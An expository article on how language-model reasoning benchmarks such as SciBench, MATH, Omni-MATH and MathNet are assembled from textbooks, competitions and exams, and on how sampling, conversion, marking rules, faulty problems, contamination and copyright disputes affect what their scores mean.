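# How reasoning benchmarks for language models are built from textbooks and competitions

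## What a reasoning benchmark contains and how one is built

A reasoning benchmark is a fixed set of problems that researchers give to language models to measure how well they reason. Many benchmarks consist of textbook exercises, competition problems, or university exam questions originally written for people. To build one, researchers choose sources, discard some of the material, convert printed pages into text a model can read, check the result, and set a rule for which answers count as correct. A model's score is the percentage of problems it answers correctly. Researchers and companies use these scores to compare models and track progress from year to year.

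To build SciBench, first released in 2023, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) collected 869 problems from ten university textbooks in physics, chemistry and mathematics. They thought earlier benchmarks were too easy, because most covered school subjects or needed little beyond basic arithmetic.

### Problems, reference answers, marks and scores

A problem is one question, together with any figure it needs. The dataset stores each problem with a reference answer, which a person or program compares with the model's answer. In one SciBench problem, a cup of coffee poured at 200 °F cools to 190 °F in one minute in a room at 70 °F. The model must calculate how long after pouring the coffee reaches 150 °F, and the reference answer is 6.07 minutes.

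The marking rule compares the model's answer with the reference answer and gives a mark, usually 1 or 0. For textbook problems, SciBench compares the final numbers and allows a relative error of 5%. If a is the model's answer and r the reference answer, the mark is 1 when |a − r| ≤ 0.05 × |r|, and 0 otherwise. For the coffee problem, any answer from about 5.77 to 6.37 minutes gets a mark of 1. The score is the average mark over all problems, written as a percentage.

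The coffee question is a final-answer problem, so the mark depends only on a short result and not on the reasoning behind it. A model scores 1 if it reaches 6.07 through two errors that cancel, and 0 if it sets up the equation perfectly but slips in the last line. Wang and colleagues also kept a private set of 103 problems from university course exams, which they graded with the instructors' own marking schemes, so a half-finished solution could earn points. This kind of grading requires a person to read the solutions, which is much of the reason builders prefer final answers.

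### What a score is evidence of

A benchmark score matters because readers take it as evidence of a wider ability, and construct validity is the degree to which the score reflects that ability. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, separates the phenomenon a benchmark is meant to measure from the task and metric that stand in for it. If the task or metric represents the phenomenon poorly, the score is weaker evidence of the ability. In GSM8K, a well-known set of grade-school word problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is answering the word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the reference answer. In SciBench, the phenomenon is college-level scientific problem solving, the task is answering textbook exercises with numerical answers, and the metric is the share of answers within 5%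 of the reference answer.

Researchers can measure a person's height directly, but they can only estimate an ability such as mathematical reasoning from indirect signs. In psychological testing, a theoretical quantity of this kind is called a "construct". *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) uses two criteria that the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl set out in 1955. Scores on tests of the same ability should rise and fall together (convergent validity), and the pattern of correlations should also distinguish that ability from others (discriminant validity).

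In *Demystifying Scientific Problem-Solving in LLMs by Probing Knowledge and Reasoning*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested a range of models on ten science benchmarks, including SciBench, and compared each model's SciBench score with its overall result. One open model, Qwen3-32B in its thinking mode, scored much higher on SciBench than the trend would predict, matching commercial models that beat it overall. The researchers suspect that some developers tune models for particular kinds of task. One outlier is weak evidence, but if they are right, part of that model's score reflects training on exercises like SciBench's more than general scientific reasoning.

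### Faulty problems and unrepresentative selections

*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), an expert re-marking of several physics benchmarks, defines a faulty problem as one where the reference solution is wrong, the conditions contradict each other, the wording is ambiguous, or the statement omits an assumption that the solver needs and cannot infer. It distinguishes these benchmark errors from model errors, where the problem is sound but the model gets it wrong, and from grader errors, where the model is right but the marking program marks it wrong, often because the answer is in a different but equivalent mathematical form. All three are scored as zero, although only model errors reflect the model's ability.

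Some SciBench problems have wrong reference answers or omit necessary information. In *Grounding LLMs in Scientific Discovery via Embodied Actions*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had graduate students in physics and applied mathematics review problems on which OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had been marked wrong. One problem from the statistics textbook gives P(A) = 0.8, P(B) = 0.5 and P(A or B) = 0.9, and asks for the probability of both A and B. The reference answer is 0.9, which is impossible because the probability of both events cannot exceed P(B). The correct answer is 0.8 + 0.5 − 0.9 = 0.4, which the model gave. Another problem depends on a property that differs widely between refrigerants, but does not give its value.

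A benchmark can also mislead when every problem in it is sound. Bean and colleagues treat a benchmark's problems as a sample from the much larger set its builders could have used, and a sample can be unrepresentative. Their example is the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for school students that forbids calculators. Its problems use numbers that are easy to handle on paper, so a high score does not predict how well a model handles large, awkward numbers. Correcting this requires different problems, since rechecking the answers would not help.

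The selection of problems strongly affects a model's overall score on SciBench. In the paper's best configuration, GPT-4 scored 68.00% on the statistics textbook and 23.40% on the classical dynamics textbook. The published average weights each book by its number of problems, so taking more problems from one book and fewer from another would have made GPT-4's average much higher or lower.

### The steps from textbook to benchmark

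Benchmark builders usually collect problems, exclude some, convert the rest into test items, check those items and mark the models' answers, in that order. In practice the steps overlap, and a decision about marking often determines which problems are excluded.

SciBench takes its problems from three physics, four chemistry and three mathematics textbooks, all widely used in college courses. Wang and colleagues wanted college-level problems that came with detailed solutions, included figures, were hard to find online as text, and required computation beyond basic arithmetic, such as calculus or differential equations. Choosing problems that were hard to find online was meant to guard against contamination, which is a model's exposure to a benchmark's problems or answers before or during the test. The criteria describe the collection as a whole, not every problem in it. Depending on the book,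 only 9% to 22% of the problems have detailed solutions. Figures accompany 177 of the 869 problems, nearly all from two books, *Fundamentals of Physics* and *Calculus: Early Transcendentals*.

The builders excluded problems largely because they wanted a program to mark the answers. They mostly avoided multiple-choice questions, which reward guessing, and concentrated on problems whose answer is a single number. Requiring a numerical answer excludes proofs and explanations, however central they are to the subject. When a textbook problem had several parts, the builders either kept only the first or made each part a separate problem. Taking a problem out of context can also make it unsolvable. Zhang and colleagues found one from the dynamics book that tells the solver to include air resistance "in the previous problem" without giving that problem's data.

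Seven people did the conversion, each handling roughly 100 problems from one or two books. They ran the PDF pages through Mathpix, an optical character recognition (OCR) program, which converted the page images into text in LaTeX, the typesetting language most benchmarks use to store mathematics. The dataset stores each reference answer as a mathematical expression and as a decimal rounded to three places (√2/π and 0.450, for example), with the unit in a separate field.

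The annotators checked that every problem's LaTeX compiled without a syntax error. This catches errors such as a missing bracket, but not a 450 that the software misread as 460, because the wrong number also compiles. The team kept images of the original problems and answers so that anyone with access to them could compare the two versions later.

For marking, the model was told to give its answer as a decimal number with three digits after the point, without a unit, inside a LaTeX command that draws a box. A program extracted the contents of the box, a person looked for answers the program had missed, and the answers were then marked using the 5% rule.

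### One problem from the page to the mark

Wang and colleagues illustrate their benchmark with a problem from *Physical Chemistry: Quanta, Matter, and Change*. It concerns a black body, an idealised object whose glow depends only on its temperature. The solver has to find the ratio of its energy output at 450 nm (blue light) to its output at 700 nm (red light) when the temperature is 298 K. The Planck distribution, the formula for how such an object spreads its energy over wavelengths, gives

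ρ(λ₁)/ρ(λ₂) = (λ₂/λ₁)⁵ × (e^(hc/λ₂kT) − 1) / (e^(hc/λ₁kT) − 1),

where λ₁ is 450 nm, λ₂ is 700 nm, T is the temperature, h is Planck's constant, c the speed of light and k Boltzmann's constant. The first factor is (700/450)⁵, or about 9.11. The two exponents come to about 69.0 for red and 107.3 for blue, so the second factor is very nearly e^(−38.3), or 2.28 × 10⁻¹⁷. Multiplied out with the standard values of the constants, the ratio is 2.08 × 10⁻¹⁶. The book prints 2.10 × 10⁻¹⁶.

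The problem easily meets the selection criteria because it requires college physics and more than basic arithmetic, comes with a worked solution, and has a single number as its answer. A question asking students to explain why a body at room temperature gives off so much less blue light than red would test much the same physics, but it would be excluded because its answer is not a single number.

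Conversion is riskier because the OCR software has to get the two wavelengths and a small superscript right. If it lost the minus sign in 10⁻¹⁶, the file would still compile, but the reference answer would be wrong by 32 orders of magnitude. The builders then apply a rule peculiar to SciBench, treating a power of ten as part of the unit to avoid trouble with very large and very small numbers. In their example, they store 2.2 × 10⁻³¹ m as 2.2 with the unit 10⁻³¹ m. Under that rule, the reference answer here becomes 2.10 with the "unit" 10⁻¹⁶, although a ratio has no unit. Some such rule was necessary because 2.10 × 10⁻¹⁶ rounds to 0.000 at three decimal places.

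Recomputing the answer gives 2.08 × 10⁻¹⁶, about 1% below the book's 2.10 × 10⁻¹⁶. Rounding in the intermediate steps is enough to explain the gap, since a change of 0.01 in the exponent changes the ratio by about 1%. The gap doesn't affect grading, because the rule accepts any answer within 5% of the reference, from 1.995 × 10⁻¹⁶ to 2.205 × 10⁻¹⁶.

The same sensitivity can cause a solver who uses the correct method to be marked wrong. If the solver rounds the constants to three figures, as many textbooks do (h = 6.63 × 10⁻³⁴ J s, c = 3.00 × 10⁸ m/s, k = 1.38 × 10⁻²³ J/K), the correct formula yields 1.94 × 10⁻¹⁶, which scores 0. A tolerance of 5% is generous for the coffee problem, but here it allows an error of only about 0.05 in an exponent of 38.

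The unit rule also affects the score. The model is supposed to read the unit in the problem and leave it out of the answer, so a unit that contains 10⁻¹⁶ reveals the answer's order of magnitude. This seems to have happened in one of the GPT-4 attempts that the paper prints. The model wrote down the right formula but made an arithmetic error and got a ratio of about 4.39, which would mean that a body at room temperature emits more blue light than red. The paper lists its final answer as 4.39 × 10⁻¹⁶. That is outside the tolerance and scores 0, but an equally wrong calculation that ended at 2.1 would have scored 1.

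### SciBench scores then and now

GPT-4 had the best average in the 2024 paper, 43.22%, with a few worked examples in its prompt and Python for the calculations. In February 2026, Zhang and colleagues reported 75.2% for GPT-5.2 without any worked examples.

Both percentages cover only some of the 869 problems. The book-by-book results imply that GPT-4's 43.22% is 252 correct answers out of 583. GPT-5.2's score is 437 out of 580, which excludes the 177 problems with figures and 112 others with worked solutions. The Planck problem has a worked solution, so it would not count towards the score. The difference between 583 and 580 may come from a revision, since the code repository *SciBench*, by Wang, Hu and colleagues, mentions minor changes to the data and keeps the older version in a separate branch.

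Newer models such as GPT-5.2 could also have been trained on the problems. The builders chose problems that were hard to find as text, but xw27's public dataset page, *scibench* (2023), dates from 21 July 2023, so this precaution works only for models trained before then. How much any such exposure contributed to the rise from 43% to 75% is unknown.

Marking may have the opposite effect and make scores too low. Zhang and colleagues classed 35.7% of GPT-5.2's failures as answers more than 100 times too large or too small, which they attributed to lost units or exponents. Their example is an answer of 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ against a reference answer of 2.6. SciBench's unit rule would produce the same mismatch from a correct answer written out in full. The group contains either 25 problems or about 51, because the percentages in their error analysis fit a total of 70 cases, but GPT-5.2 had 143 failures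 (580 − 437). If the rule wrongly rejected every answer in the group, GPT-5.2's true score would be 79.7% with 25 problems or 84.1% with 51.

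## Choosing textbooks, competitions and exams as sources

Textbooks, competitions and exams offer problems that already have answers, which saves benchmark builders most of the work of writing their own. Textbook authors write problems to help students practise a method, competition organisers to rank strong contestants, and examiners to find out who has learned the course. These purposes shape the problems, and therefore what a model must be able to do to score well.

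### What each source supplies

A textbook exercise usually comes soon after the method students need to solve it, and its wording often includes the name of that method. For example, Wang and colleagues print SciBench's Planck problem under the heading "Using the Planck distribution". Another of their problems includes an instruction to use the van der Waals equation to find the pressure of a gas.

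One of SciBench's statistics problems reveals even more of its solution. Two groups of 25 people take part in a medical study, and each person has a 50% chance of dropping out. If X people leave the first group and Y leave the second, what is the probability that Y is at least X + 2? The problem comes with a hint to consider the distribution of Y − X + 25, which is the key step. The number of people who stay in the first group is 25 − X, and staying is as likely as leaving. Y + (25 − X) therefore has the same distribution as the number of heads in 50 tosses of a fair coin, and the answer is the probability of 27 or more heads, which is 0.336. With the hint, the problem tests only whether a model can carry out the method, not find it.

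Many textbook problems need only one formula. *MatSciBench* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,340 problems from ten materials-science textbooks. In its sample problem, the solver must find the minimum yield strength σ of a steel spring with a stiffness E of 207 GPa and a modulus of resilience U (the energy per unit volume that it can absorb and still spring back) of at least 2.07 MPa. Since U = σ²/2E, σ = √(2UE) = 926 MPa. This problem is among the 57.2% that the researchers label easy. They measured difficulty by the length of six models' responses, so easy problems are those that models tend to answer briefly.

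Competition problems usually hide the method. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, presented 12,500 problems, which they described as coming from US high school competitions. They wanted problems that standard school techniques would not solve directly, so that a solver would have to find a promising approach first. One problem from the test set asks for the minimum of

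√(58 − 42x) + √(149 − 140√(1 − x²))

for x between −1 and 1. Calculus makes this messy, but there is a short solution. Let x = cos θ. Then 58 − 42x equals 3² + 7² − 2·3·7·cos θ, so by the law of cosines the first square root is the third side of a triangle whose other sides, 3 and 7, meet at the angle θ. In the same way, the second square root is the third side of a triangle with sides 7 and 10 that meet at 90° − θ. Joined along the side of length 7, the triangles turn the sum into the length of a path between the ends of two perpendicular lines, one 3 long and the other 10. The path is shortest when it is straight, so the minimum is √(3² + 10²) = √109, or about 10.4.

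Contestants know that a solution like this exists, because the organisers would not have set the problem otherwise, but people working in research or engineering have no such assurance. Practice at competitions also seems to help a great deal. Hendrycks and colleagues gave 20 of the problems to six university students, who had an hour and no calculator. A student who disliked mathematics solved 8, while the two with the strongest competition records solved 18 each. These results give only a rough idea of the size of the effect, because there were just six students and four of them co-wrote the paper.

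Scores on competition benchmarks depend on the mix of topics, just as SciBench scores depend on the mix of books. *Omni-MATH* (Gao, Song et al., 2024) tested models on 4,428 olympiad-level problems. The best model at the time, OpenAI's o1-mini, solved 67.82% of the algebra problems but 37.68% of the discrete mathematics problems, which include counting and graph theory.

Exams follow a syllabus, so they cover what one instructor or examining board decided to teach and test. SciBench's private exam set comes from seven midterm and final exams in data mining, machine learning and differential equations. Exams can also come with records of how students performed, which textbooks rarely include. GPT-4 scored 64.44% on the data mining midterm, where students averaged 80.18%, and 42.67% on the final, where they averaged 72.71%. Those students had just taken the course, so their results are weak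 evidence of how GPT-4 would compare with scientists or with students elsewhere.

### Choosing books that are easy to obtain

For MatSciBench, Zhang and colleagues listed the main subfields of materials science, then looked for textbooks in each that were accessible online and included solutions to exercises. Experts in the field guided and checked the choice. The SciBench team had nearly the opposite preference, for problems that were hard to find online. Three researchers worked on both benchmarks, including SciBench's first author, Xiaoxuan Wang.

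Both policies have drawbacks. MatSciBench has detailed solutions for 946 of its problems, or 71%, a far larger share than SciBench. Researchers can use full solutions to see where a model went wrong. But companies that gather training text can also find books that are accessible online. The MatSciBench team looked for signs that this had happened and found none, but they tested only small models, not the much larger ones that scored highest. SciBench's precaution was also limited, since anyone with the same PDFs could extract the text with similar OCR software.

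Availability also affects the balance of subjects. Five of MatSciBench's specialised books, on mechanical behaviour, electronic materials, process selection, ceramics and metallurgy, supply between 27 and 83 problems each, and 238 in total. The other 1,102 problems come from four general introductions and a book on polymers. The team chose books to cover a list of subfields, but how much each book counted towards the score depended largely on how many usable problems it contained.

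### Convenience sampling and the meaning of "reasoning"

Convenience sampling means studying whatever cases are easiest to get. Bean and colleagues looked for it in their review and distinguished it from three more deliberate methods. In targeted sampling, builders map the range of possible tasks and choose from across it. In criterion sampling, they filter a larger collection by stated rules. In random sampling, they define the range of tasks and pick from it at random. Many benchmarks combine several methods.

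| Sampling method | Only method used | Used with other methods |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted | 17.5% | 37.7% |
| Convenience | 12.3% | 27.0% |
| Criterion | 10.8% | 35.4% |
| Random | 7.0% | 10.1% |

MatSciBench would count as a combination of sampling methods, because its builders targeted subfields and then used the books they could get. SciBench is closer to criterion sampling, although its criteria alone did not determine which ten books the team used.

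The review also found a lot of reuse. Builders took material from existing benchmarks for 42.6% of the benchmarks reviewed and from human exams or other existing sources for 38.2%. They wrote new problems for 43.3% and generated some with language models for 31.2%. These groups overlap because only a third of the benchmarks relied on a single source. For 7.7%, the only source was another benchmark. Builders who reuse problems also keep the earlier team's selection and any mistakes in it, so Bean and colleagues advise them to explain what they changed and report scores on the old and new versions side by side.

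These percentages are approximate because they depend on reviewers' judgements. Two reviewers independently read a sample of 46 papers, and their agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

Reasoning problems are especially hard to sample at random because a builder must first decide which problems count as reasoning, and researchers disagree about that. Among the reviewed benchmarks that defined what they measured, 47.8% used a contested definition. When builders take what is available, "reasoning" in practice means whatever skills those problems require. The square-root problem from MATH requires spotting a hidden triangle, while the steel spring problem requires recalling a formula and rearranging it. Both skills are reasonable to test, but a model could be good at one and poor at the other.

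Textbook exercises chosen for convenience can still rank models in roughly the right order, provided that models that do well on them also tend to do well on other scientific problems. The percentage is harder to interpret. A model that scores 75% on SciBench has solved three quarters of a particular set of exercises, and there is no good way to convert that into a share of college science. Bean and colleagues take a similar view of GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. They consider it a generally valid test of grade-school mathematics but want more clarity when people treat its scores as a measure of logical reasoning.

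### Official booklets and forum copies

After choosing a competition, benchmark builders must decide which copy of its problems to use. Organisers publish official booklets, and contestants post the same problems online with their own solutions. Many of these posts are on the forum of Art of Problem Solving (AoPS), a US company that teaches competition mathematics.

*MathNet* (Wen, Zainal and colleagues, 2026) uses only official material. The researchers extracted about 30,700 problems with solutions from 1,595 PDF volumes, which came from 47 countries and contained more than 25,000 pages in 17 languages. The president of the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and the chair of its foundation helped them contact national team leaders. Navid Safaei, one of the researchers, had been collecting booklets from IMOs since 2006 and had scanned many by hand.

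Wen and colleagues present this as an improvement on benchmarks that depend on forums. Their example is a 2023 olympiad problem that has an official solution in MathNet but whose source in Omni-MATH is a forum discussion. The example is fair, but forum problems make up only about a fifth of Omni-MATH. Gao and colleagues, who built Omni-MATH, also preferred official solutions. Of their 4,428 problems, 3,242 come from competition websites, 298 from the AoPS wiki, which they regard as having recognised solutions, and 888 from the forum.

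Gao and colleagues warned that forum solutions might be wrong, so they filtered them. They started with 17,502 forum problems and dropped any with fewer than three answers or with answers that disagreed. This and other filtering left 1,100 problems. Four annotators, two per problem, then checked whether the forum's most common answer matched the stored one. The team reported 92.7% accuracy at this stage. They removed the inconsistent cases, checked a sample of 150, and found 146 (97.3%) correct. If the same error rate applied to all 888 forum problems, about 24 would have a wrong reference answer, or roughly 0.5% of the whole benchmark.

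The filter probably had a larger effect on which problems were included. Only 5% of the forum problems passed it, and a problem was more likely to pass if several people had posted solutions and all reached the same answer. This favours popular problems, and perhaps easier ones. Agreement on a forum is also imperfect evidence that an answer is correct, because people can read and repeat each other's mistakes.

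### How MathNet paired problems with solutions

In official booklets, a problem and its solution may be many pages apart. Some booklets print all the problems first and the solutions later, while others alternate them. Numbering differs between countries and sometimes within a single booklet. Wen and colleagues considered fixed text-matching rules too fragile for this variation and used language models instead.

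The researchers first converted every booklet to text with dots-ocr, a multilingual OCR program. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash then read the text and returned only the line numbers of each problem and its solution. It also recorded the source file and page, so that people could trace a problem back to its booklet. The researchers then gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 the text at those lines, plus some extra text on either side in case Gemini had cut something off. GPT-4.1 extracted the problem and solution and formatted them for LaTeX. Because the line numbers had already located each solution, GPT-4.1 did not have to read a whole booklet at once to find one that was far from its problem.

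The team kept a pair only if three checks agreed:

- A program compared the extracted text with the original OCR output. A large difference would suggest that a model had changed the content as well as the formatting.
- GPT-4.1 compared the extracted pair with images of the original pages. It looked for OCR errors, wrong figures, solutions that belonged to other problems, and incomplete solutions.
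- People reviewed the cases with low confidence scores.

People looked only at the doubtful cases, so for most pairs the agreement must have come from the two automatic checks. GPT-4.1 took part in both extraction and checking, so the same weakness is more likely to cause an error and then hide it. The page images reduce this risk because they let the model compare its work with the original. All three checks compare MathNet with the booklet, so they would not catch mistakes in the booklet itself.

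MathNet uses official sources, but its coverage still depends on which booklets the team could get. It has US competitions from 1985 to 2025 but only a single year each from Moldova and the Philippines, and South Africa is the only African country on its list. Even so, it is much broader than collections that draw mainly on American and Chinese contests.

### Permission and copyright

Even problems that are easy to copy may be under copyright. Wang and colleagues got permission from the instructors for the private exam set in SciBench. They relied on fair use for the textbook problems. Fair use is the US rule that allows some copying without permission for purposes such as research. Courts consider, among other things, the purpose of the copying, how much was taken, and its effect on the market for the original. The team argued that their dataset was for academic use only and that they had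 taken only a small part of each book.

Hendrycks and colleagues defended MATH on broader grounds. They wrote that the Mathematical Association of America (MAA), which runs several major US competitions, had created the problems but had given up its rights, because for decades it had not stopped other organisations from selling them. They said courts had ruled this way, but cited no case. They also argued that the dataset was fair use even if the MAA still had its rights, because they were not selling it and it was unlikely to hurt the value of the originals. They released it under the MIT licence, which lets anyone reuse it commercially.

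On 2 January 2025, Art of Problem Solving (AoPS, 2025) sent a takedown notice for MATH to Hugging Face, which hosts datasets and models. The company had compared MATH with Alcumus, its online practice system, and found that more than 10,000 of the 12,500 problems were a close textual match. It said that its staff had written all of the solutions to these problems and some of the problems themselves, and that the rest of the problems came from competitions that had given AoPS permission to use them.

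In one of its examples, a geometry problem about a circular fountain came from a 2005 MATHCOUNTS competition, but the solution stored in MATH is word for word the one that AoPS says its employee wrote. Permission from a competition to use a problem would not cover a solution that somebody else wrote. With MathNet, the national teams that set the problems also wrote the solutions, so it is clearer whom to ask. However, Wen and colleagues acknowledge IMO officials for help with collecting material, which is different from a licence to publish it.

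Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for Mathematics Aptitude Test of Heuristics (MATH) dataset* confirms that the site disabled access after a takedown notice under the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act. Such a notice gives only one side's account, and the removal does not settle who owns the problems or whether using them was fair.

If the company's account is right, it also changes what MATH measures. Another example in the notice is to find the smallest possible dot product of two vectors with lengths 3 and 4. The dot product is 3 × 4 × cos θ, so the answer is −12, when the vectors point in opposite directions. AoPS says an employee wrote this problem for Alcumus in 2019. It is closer to a textbook exercise than to the square-root problem, yet MATH presents both as competition mathematics. The notice does not give the number of matching problems that AoPS staff wrote.

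Removing the dataset from one page did little to stop people using it. In a GitHub discussion started by Chenxi622 (2025), a contributor to an evaluation tool suggested on 10 January that users load the problems from another copy on Hugging Face. AoPS had already asked the site to find and remove datasets derived from MATH, including any with a different name that did not mention the original.

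## Excluding problems whose answers are hard to mark

Once builders have a source, they usually discard problems that a program cannot mark by comparing a short answer with a stored one. These usually include proofs, constructions, estimates, problems with several valid answers, problems that need a figure, and questions that depend on earlier ones. Excluding them makes marking easier and more consistent, but it also narrows the range of ability that the score reflects. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a paper on the mathematics evaluation platform MathArena, warns that builders often choose whatever is easiest to grade over tasks that matter more in practice.

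### When hard-to-mark problems stay in

The olympiad-level benchmark Omni-MATH kept too many problems whose answers are hard to mark. A language model, called the judge, marks each problem only on whether the final answer matches the reference answer. Ballon, Algaba and colleagues audited the whole set in *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge* (January 2026). They first made every problem compile as LaTeX. A mathematician then read all the problems twice, checking whether each could be solved from the information given and whether a short reference answer was enough to mark it.

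The revised dataset, Omni-MATH-2, keeps all 4,428 entries. The team edited 647 of them (14.6%), for example by restoring missing information or multiple-choice options, and tagged 247 (5.6%) as unsuitable for ordinary marking. The tags cover 115 proofs, 61 problems with images, 54 estimates and 25 entries to delete, and some problems have more than one tag. Removing the tagged problems leaves 4,181 for final-answer marking. The team did not systematically check the reference answers, so some may still be wrong.

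One of the 61 image problems asks for the perimeter of "the figure shown" when x = 3, but Omni-MATH does not include the figure. The figure's sides are x, x + 1, 6 and 10, so the perimeter is 2x + 17 = 23. OpenAI's GPT-5 replied that the figure was missing and asked for it. Omni-Judge, the judge released with the benchmark, marked this reply wrong. Nobody could work out the answer from the text alone, so the mark doesn't show whether GPT-5 can do the geometry. A model that made up a shape and happened to get 23 would have been marked correct.

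GPT-5 gave this kind of reply to 28 of the 61 image problems, and Ballon and colleagues confirmed by hand that the text of those problems lacked the necessary information. Omni-Judge marked 27 of the 28 replies as wrong. GPT-5 mini, the judge the team compared it with, marked all 28 as wrong.

The entries to delete include duplicates, empty problems and problems that contain their own solution. One entry asks for the smallest positive integer that does not appear in any problem of the HMMT November tournament, a student competition, in 2023. Solving it requires every question paper from the event, but GPT-5 answered correctly without them. The auditors treat this as a possible sign that the competition was in its training data.

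### What each exclusion removes

Proofs test whether a solver can cover every case and recognise when the argument is complete, which final answers do not. One of the proof problems in Omni-MATH starts from a smooth function h(x, y) and defines ρ = y·∂h/∂x − x·∂h/∂y. The task is to decide whether, for any distance d and smaller radius r, there is a circle of radius r, centred at distance d from the origin, over whose interior ρ integrates to zero. GPT-5 answered "True" and proved it by moving the disc once around the origin. The integral of h over the disc returns to its starting value, so its rate of change must be zero at some point. That rate is, up to sign, the integral of ρ over the disc.

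The reference answer was "Proven: such a circle S exists." Omni-Judge marked GPT-5's answer, "True", wrong on the grounds that it did not demonstrate that the circle exists. The proof played no part in the decision. By the same standard, a model could have passed by copying the wording of the reference answer without offering any argument.

Constructions are also hard to mark, because many different answers can be right. *MathConstruct* (Balunović, Dekoninck et al., 2025) gives the example of finding a square matrix of rank at most 3 (no more than three independent rows) with zeros on the main diagonal and positive numbers everywhere else. Putting (i − j)² in row i and column j works at any size, because i² − 2ij + j² is a sum of three matrices of rank 1. Multiplying any row by a positive number gives another valid matrix, so there are infinitely many right answers, and a comparison with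 one stored matrix would reject almost all of them. Builders who exclude such problems no longer test whether a model can find an object that meets a set of conditions, as mathematicians do when they look for a counterexample.

Some benchmark builders keep problems that require a construction but mark only the numerical answer. The last problem of the 2022 IMO asks for the fewest possible "uphill paths" on an n × n board filled with the numbers from 1 to n². An uphill path starts at a cell lower than all its neighbours and moves through adjacent cells with increasing numbers. There are 2n(n − 1) pairs of adjacent cells, and each pair forms the last step of at least one uphill path, which you can find by walking back downhill from it. The cell containing 1 is also a path by itself, so there are at least 2n(n − 1) + 1 paths. The harder part is to find a board with no more than that. Balunović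 and colleagues point out that Omni-MATH accepts the formula by itself.

Estimation requires a solver to decide which parts of a calculation matter. When Omni-MATH's estimation problems were used in competition, contestants earned more points the closer they came to the exact value. One of GPT-5's estimates would have earned 18.44 points out of 20 under the competition's rule, but the judge marked it wrong because it did not equal the reference answer. Allowing a 5% error, as SciBench does, would make some of these answers count as correct, but an answer that was 4% off would then get the same mark as an exact one.

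Excluding every problem with a figure is often unnecessary. *HIPHO* (Yu, Wan et al., 2025), a benchmark of 13 physics olympiad exam papers, sorts figures by what they add. Some only illustrate a situation that the text already describes, so a builder could drop the figure and keep the problem. Others define variables or positions, or contain data that the text leaves out, and the problem can't be solved without them.

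The effect of excluding problems with figures depends on the subject. *ProofGap* (2026), built from Demidovich's *Problems in Mathematical Analysis*, drops all problems that depend on figures, which probably matters less in analysis than it would in geometry or mechanics. Excluding these problems can also hide a model's weakness with pictures. MathArena includes Kangaroo 2025, a multiple-choice competition for middle-school students that relies heavily on pictures. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 72.3% on it, below its 78.3% on much harder text competitions. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 94.9% on Kangaroo, so not all models have this weakness.

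When a question depends on an earlier part, benchmark builders can keep the parts together, repeat the necessary context or drop the later parts. Some of Omni-MATH's source problems were split into separate entries for parts a, b and c, which left b and c without the information they needed. ProofGap separates sub-questions only if they are independent of each other. A benchmark that leaves out dependent parts altogether no longer tests whether a model can carry a result through a long solution without contradicting itself.

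### Turning a proof into a final-answer problem

Benchmark builders can keep proof problems by rewriting them to have short answers. *Think 360°* (2026) does this with proofs from competitions and textbooks. One example is a proof that dominoes cannot cover certain polygons made of unit squares. The squares are coloured like a chessboard, with b black and w white, and B and W are the lengths of the boundary along black and white squares. Every inner edge separates a black square from a white one, so 4b − B and 4w − W both equal the number of inner edges, and 4(b − w) = B − W. If B and W differ, so do b and w, and dominoes cannot cover the polygon because each domino covers one square of each colour.

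Benchmark builders ask for the parts of a proof that can be checked, such as an equation or the conclusion. For example, the question of whether dominoes can cover a given polygon has a yes-or-no answer. A model can answer "no" without giving the colouring argument that proves the covering is impossible.

*Conjecturing* (2025) rewrites proof problems so that the answer is a number or a formula. Where that is not feasible, the model has to decide whether a statement is true or false. Rewriting a problem in these ways can add a step, because the solver must find the claim as well as justify it, but the benchmark marks only the claim.

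*Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (Sheng, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) uses two formats for inequalities. The training problems were rewritten from two textbooks, and olympiad medallists wrote 200 new ones for the test. In one format, the model chooses the right relation between two expressions from six options. In the other, it must find a constant. The paper's simplest example starts from the textbook inequality a + b ≥ 2√(ab) for positive a and b, and the model must find the largest C for which a + b ≥ C√(ab) always holds. Trying a = b = 1 shows that C cannot be more than 2. A solver who assumes that the equal case is the extreme one can then answer 2 without a proof. The proof also needs the fact that (√a − √b)² is never negative, which is the only step that covers all values of a and b.

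### The odds of guessing correctly

With five options, a random guess is right 1 time in 5. A model that can solve 60% of the problems and guesses at random on the rest would score 68% on average, since 60 + 40/5 = 68. On a yes-or-no test, the same model would score 80%.

AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a uniformly random guess is right 1 time in 1,000. On a paper of 15 problems, such guessing would get an average of 0.015 right. A solver can improve these odds by ruling out some answers. Knowing that the answer is even halves the possibilities, and knowing that it is a multiple of 7 below 100 leaves only 15. A solver can also work out a few small cases, spot a pattern and extend it without proving that it continues.

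The answer format can make wrong work look right. AIME problems often have a fraction m/n as their real answer and ask for m + n, so that the result is a whole number. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) describes a solution that got the wrong pair of numbers but the right total, because 9 + 20 and 7 + 22 both make 29. There are 28 positive fractions in lowest terms whose numerator and denominator add up to 29. To make lucky answers less likely, Balunović and colleagues generally avoided constructions whose result was a single integer.

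### How often faulty reasoning gives a correct answer

The Miracle Steps paper is named after solutions that jump from invalid working to the correct answer. In one, the model solves its own wrong equation and gets x = −827, then writes the correct answer, x = 73, on the next line.

In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) had people check solutions with correct final answers for missing steps, logical errors, miscalculations and misunderstood concepts. They tested open Llama and Qwen models on MATH, AIME and Omni-MATH. For the largest Qwen model, a higher share of correct answers had faulty solutions on the harder benchmarks. Generating many solutions and choosing the best did not solve the problem. The models are old now, and the count of faulty solutions includes those with too little explanation, which is a milder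 fault than a false step.

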